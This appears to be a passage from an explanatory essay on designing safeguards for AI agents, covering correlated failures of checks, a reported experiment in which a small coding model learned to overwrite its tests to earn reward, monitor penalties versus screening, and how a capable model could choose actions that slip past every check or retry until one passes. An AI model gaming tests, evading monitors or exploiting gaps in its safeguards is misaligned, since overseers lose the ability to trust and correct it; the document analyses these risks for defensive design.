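A plain rule is more independent than another model because it doesn't interpret anything. A login without deletion rights blocks every deletion, however convincing the reason seems. But a rule can still depend on the same information as a model. For example, a rule that allows deletion only on databases that the inventory lists as test databases would let the agent wipe db-2.

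Separating the safeguards also has limits and drawbacks. *Modelling common cause failures of large digital I&C systems* (2014), a study of nuclear plant controls, notes that diversity reduces common-cause failures but never eliminates them. Rausand and Lundteigen add that some industries avoid diverse equipment because its complexity can lead to maintenance mistakes, as Perrow would expect.

Designers can estimate β by running every check on the same set of dangerous actions. If two checks each miss 100 out of 1,000 actions and their misses are independent, about 10 actions will get past both. If 18 get past both, β is about 10%. But the test has to include possible shared causes of failure. If every inventory entry in it is correct, designers won't learn what happens when one is wrong.

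### When training rewards passing the check

If a safeguard's verdict is part of the reward, or if the safeguard blocks attempts that would otherwise have earned reward, training favours behaviour that passes the safeguard, whether or not that behaviour is safe.

Training can greatly increase a check's miss rate even if the check doesn't change. Suppose that of 100 dangerous attempts, 90 are of a familiar kind that the check catches 99% of the time, and 10 are of an unusual kind that it catches only 20% of the time. The check misses 0.9 + 8 attempts, or about 9%. But only the attempts it misses earn the reward, so the unusual kind becomes more common during training. If the proportions reverse, the check misses 0.1 + 72 attempts, or about 72%.

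Norman adds a fourth problem to Sagan's three, a similar pressure on people. When safety requirements get in the way of the work, the most dedicated workers bypass them, because the deadline is certain and an accident is unlikely. OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a July 2026 evaluation, and METR judged that they were mainly trying to understand how they were scored. Training on scores could encourage that aim, though the incident doesn't establish that it did.

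### A benchmark with a small coding model

*Steering RL Training* tested whether monitors can prevent reward hacking during training or only teach a model to hide it. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, on medium and hard programming problems from the practice site LeetCode. They rewarded the model for writing programs that passed a set of tests, but deliberately left a flaw that let a program replace those tests with its own.

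Before training, the model cheated or tried to cheat in 0.09% of its answers. In every run with the flaw and no countermeasure, it learned to cheat within about 80 to 100 training steps. After training, it cheated in 79% of its answers to new problems. In another 14%, it solved the problem correctly but still tried to replace the tests. A model trained on the same problems without the flaw almost never cheated.

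The researchers then used a *monitor*, a check that flags answers as cheating. They either subtracted a penalty from the reward for each flagged answer or left flagged answers out of training, which is called screening. They tried both methods with several monitors. The first was always correct, and they made less accurate versions of it by reversing some of its verdicts. They also used a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, and a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. They ran each combination of method and monitor three times.

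| Monitor | Accuracy during training | Result with penalties | Result with screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | About 0% cheating | 0.9% cheating |
| Probe | 80% (with penalties) | 0% cheating | One run in three learned to cheat |
| Language model | About 50% | Cheating largely prevented | Two runs in three learned to cheat |

The perfect monitor prevented nearly all cheating, and the model solved slightly more problems than one trained without the flaw. Even so, cheating rose slowly with screening. Screening removed the cheating answers but still rewarded correct answers in which the model had also tried to replace the tests, so the model tried to replace them more often.

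Overall accuracy was a poor guide to how well a monitor worked. The model learned to cheat in one run in three with penalties from a 90% accurate monitor, but in none with penalties from the probe, which was 80% accurate. The researchers suggest that the probe may have detected early signs of cheating. The language model monitor had low accuracy but caught about 85% to 95% of the cheating answers. It also flagged many honest answers, so the model being trained learned less about programming. A monitor's miss rate and false-block rate therefore matter separately in training, as they do in an approval check.

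The size of the penalty matters too. Suppose a successful cheat earns 1 point, an ordinary failure earns 0, and the monitor catches a share r of the cheating. With a penalty of P, cheating earns 1 − rP on average. This is below the reward for an ordinary failure only if

P > 1/r.

If the monitor catches 90% of cheating, the penalty P must exceed 1.11 points for cheating to lose points on average. The researchers set the penalty equal to the reward for a correct answer, so cheating still earned 0.1 points on average at that catch rate. This could be enough to reinforce cheating on hard problems, where most honest attempts earn nothing. The researchers saw such a case in a run with the 90% accurate monitor. A larger penalty would help, but it would also punish honest answers more when the monitor wrongly flags them.

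The researchers also tried telling the model during training that exploiting flaws was acceptable, and removing the instruction afterwards. The protection was modest and varied widely between runs, and in some the model learned to cheat almost completely. This doesn't conflict with Anthropic's earlier finding that a similar instruction largely prevented wider misconduct, because the Qwen experiment measured the cheating itself.

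In runs that ended in cheating, the monitors' accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points between the start and end of training. Tentative evidence suggests that the model's answers had changed in ways the monitors handled less well, but there were too few runs to confirm this. *Steering RL Training* does cite earlier work in which models learned to evade both probes and monitors that read their reasoning. The ranking of the methods is also uncertain, because there were few runs and many ended with either almost no cheating or a great deal of it.

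### Keeping evidence out of the reward

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. This *chain of thought* can reveal that a model is exploiting a flaw. But if a grader reads it and lowers the reward for suspicious reasoning, the model can raise its reward by behaving better or by writing reasoning that looks better. As of September 2026, OpenAI's practice is to hide the chain of thought from automated graders during training, which removes the direct reward for reasoning that looks good.

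The practice gives up a signal that could have reduced cheating in the short term. It also doesn't guarantee that the reasoning stays informative, because training on the answers changes the same network that produces the reasoning.

When a monitor outside training finds cheating, the developer can repair the tests and retrain the model instead of adding the monitor's verdict to the reward. In the Qwen experiment, removing the flaw was as effective as the best monitor. But a developer may not find every flaw, and using the monitor to choose between models also favors, to some extent, models whose cheating it misses. If a developer trains 20 versions of a model that all cheat, and the monitor misses 10% of cheating models, about two will pass and the developer may release one of them.

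Ordinary use can create the same pressure if a developer trains the next model on records of sessions that ended successfully. In some of these sessions, an agent will have taken a harmful shortcut that the check missed. The developer should use a different method to look for these shortcuts.

### A model that works against its safeguards

The most serious objection to designing for mistakes is that the safeguards may not hold against a capable model that deliberately works against them. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* notes that Reason's picture emphasizes randomness rather than deliberate action. The holes in different safeguards line up by chance in that picture, but an AI model that knows its safeguards could look for places where the holes already line up.

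Suppose an agent could take 1,000 dangerous actions, and three independent checks each miss 10% of them. On average, one action gets past all three. An agent that takes one of the 1,000 at random by mistake has a 0.1% chance of choosing that one, but a model that knows which action it is can choose it every time. The combined miss rate of 0.1% is therefore almost useless for judging how safe the system is. If 10% of each check's misses come from a cause shared by all three (β = 10%), about 11 actions get past them all.

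Such a model is also more likely to get past a check if it can try repeatedly. If a check has an independent 10% chance of missing each attempt, the chance that at least one of three attempts gets through is 27% (1 − 0.9³). Anthropic's auto mode stops an agent after three blocks in a row, which suits an agent that misunderstood its task. But for a severe action, the harness should stop the agent and alert a person after the first block.

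A second model may be a poor check on the first if both had the same training. The model that learned to cheat in Anthropic's experiment sometimes tried to sabotage a tool for detecting cheating, so using such a model as a reviewer could make the review useless.

Despite this objection, safeguards designed for mistakes still prevent the kinds of failure that companies have mostly seen so far, such as deleted databases and misread requests. Some also work regardless of the model's aim. An agent that has no access to a database can't delete it, whether through confusion or hostility, unless it finds another route or a flaw in the software that enforces the limit.

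Safeguards also produce evidence. If a model needs five forbidden steps to do serious harm and a check independently catches half of such steps, the chance that it catches none is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. A model that chooses steps the check is likely to miss is more likely to escape detection. But even one blocked step gives people a reason to investigate, provided the record is kept where the model can't change it.

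A blocked deletion could come from a mistaken agent or a hostile one, and people may need to examine many cases to tell which. A lack of blocked attempts doesn't prove good intentions, because a capable hostile model could wait until it expects to succeed. To learn how its safeguards perform against such a model, a company has to test them with people or models that are trying to defeat them. Where such a model's success would be intolerable, the company should not use miss rates measured on honest mistakes to justify giving a model the access it would need.
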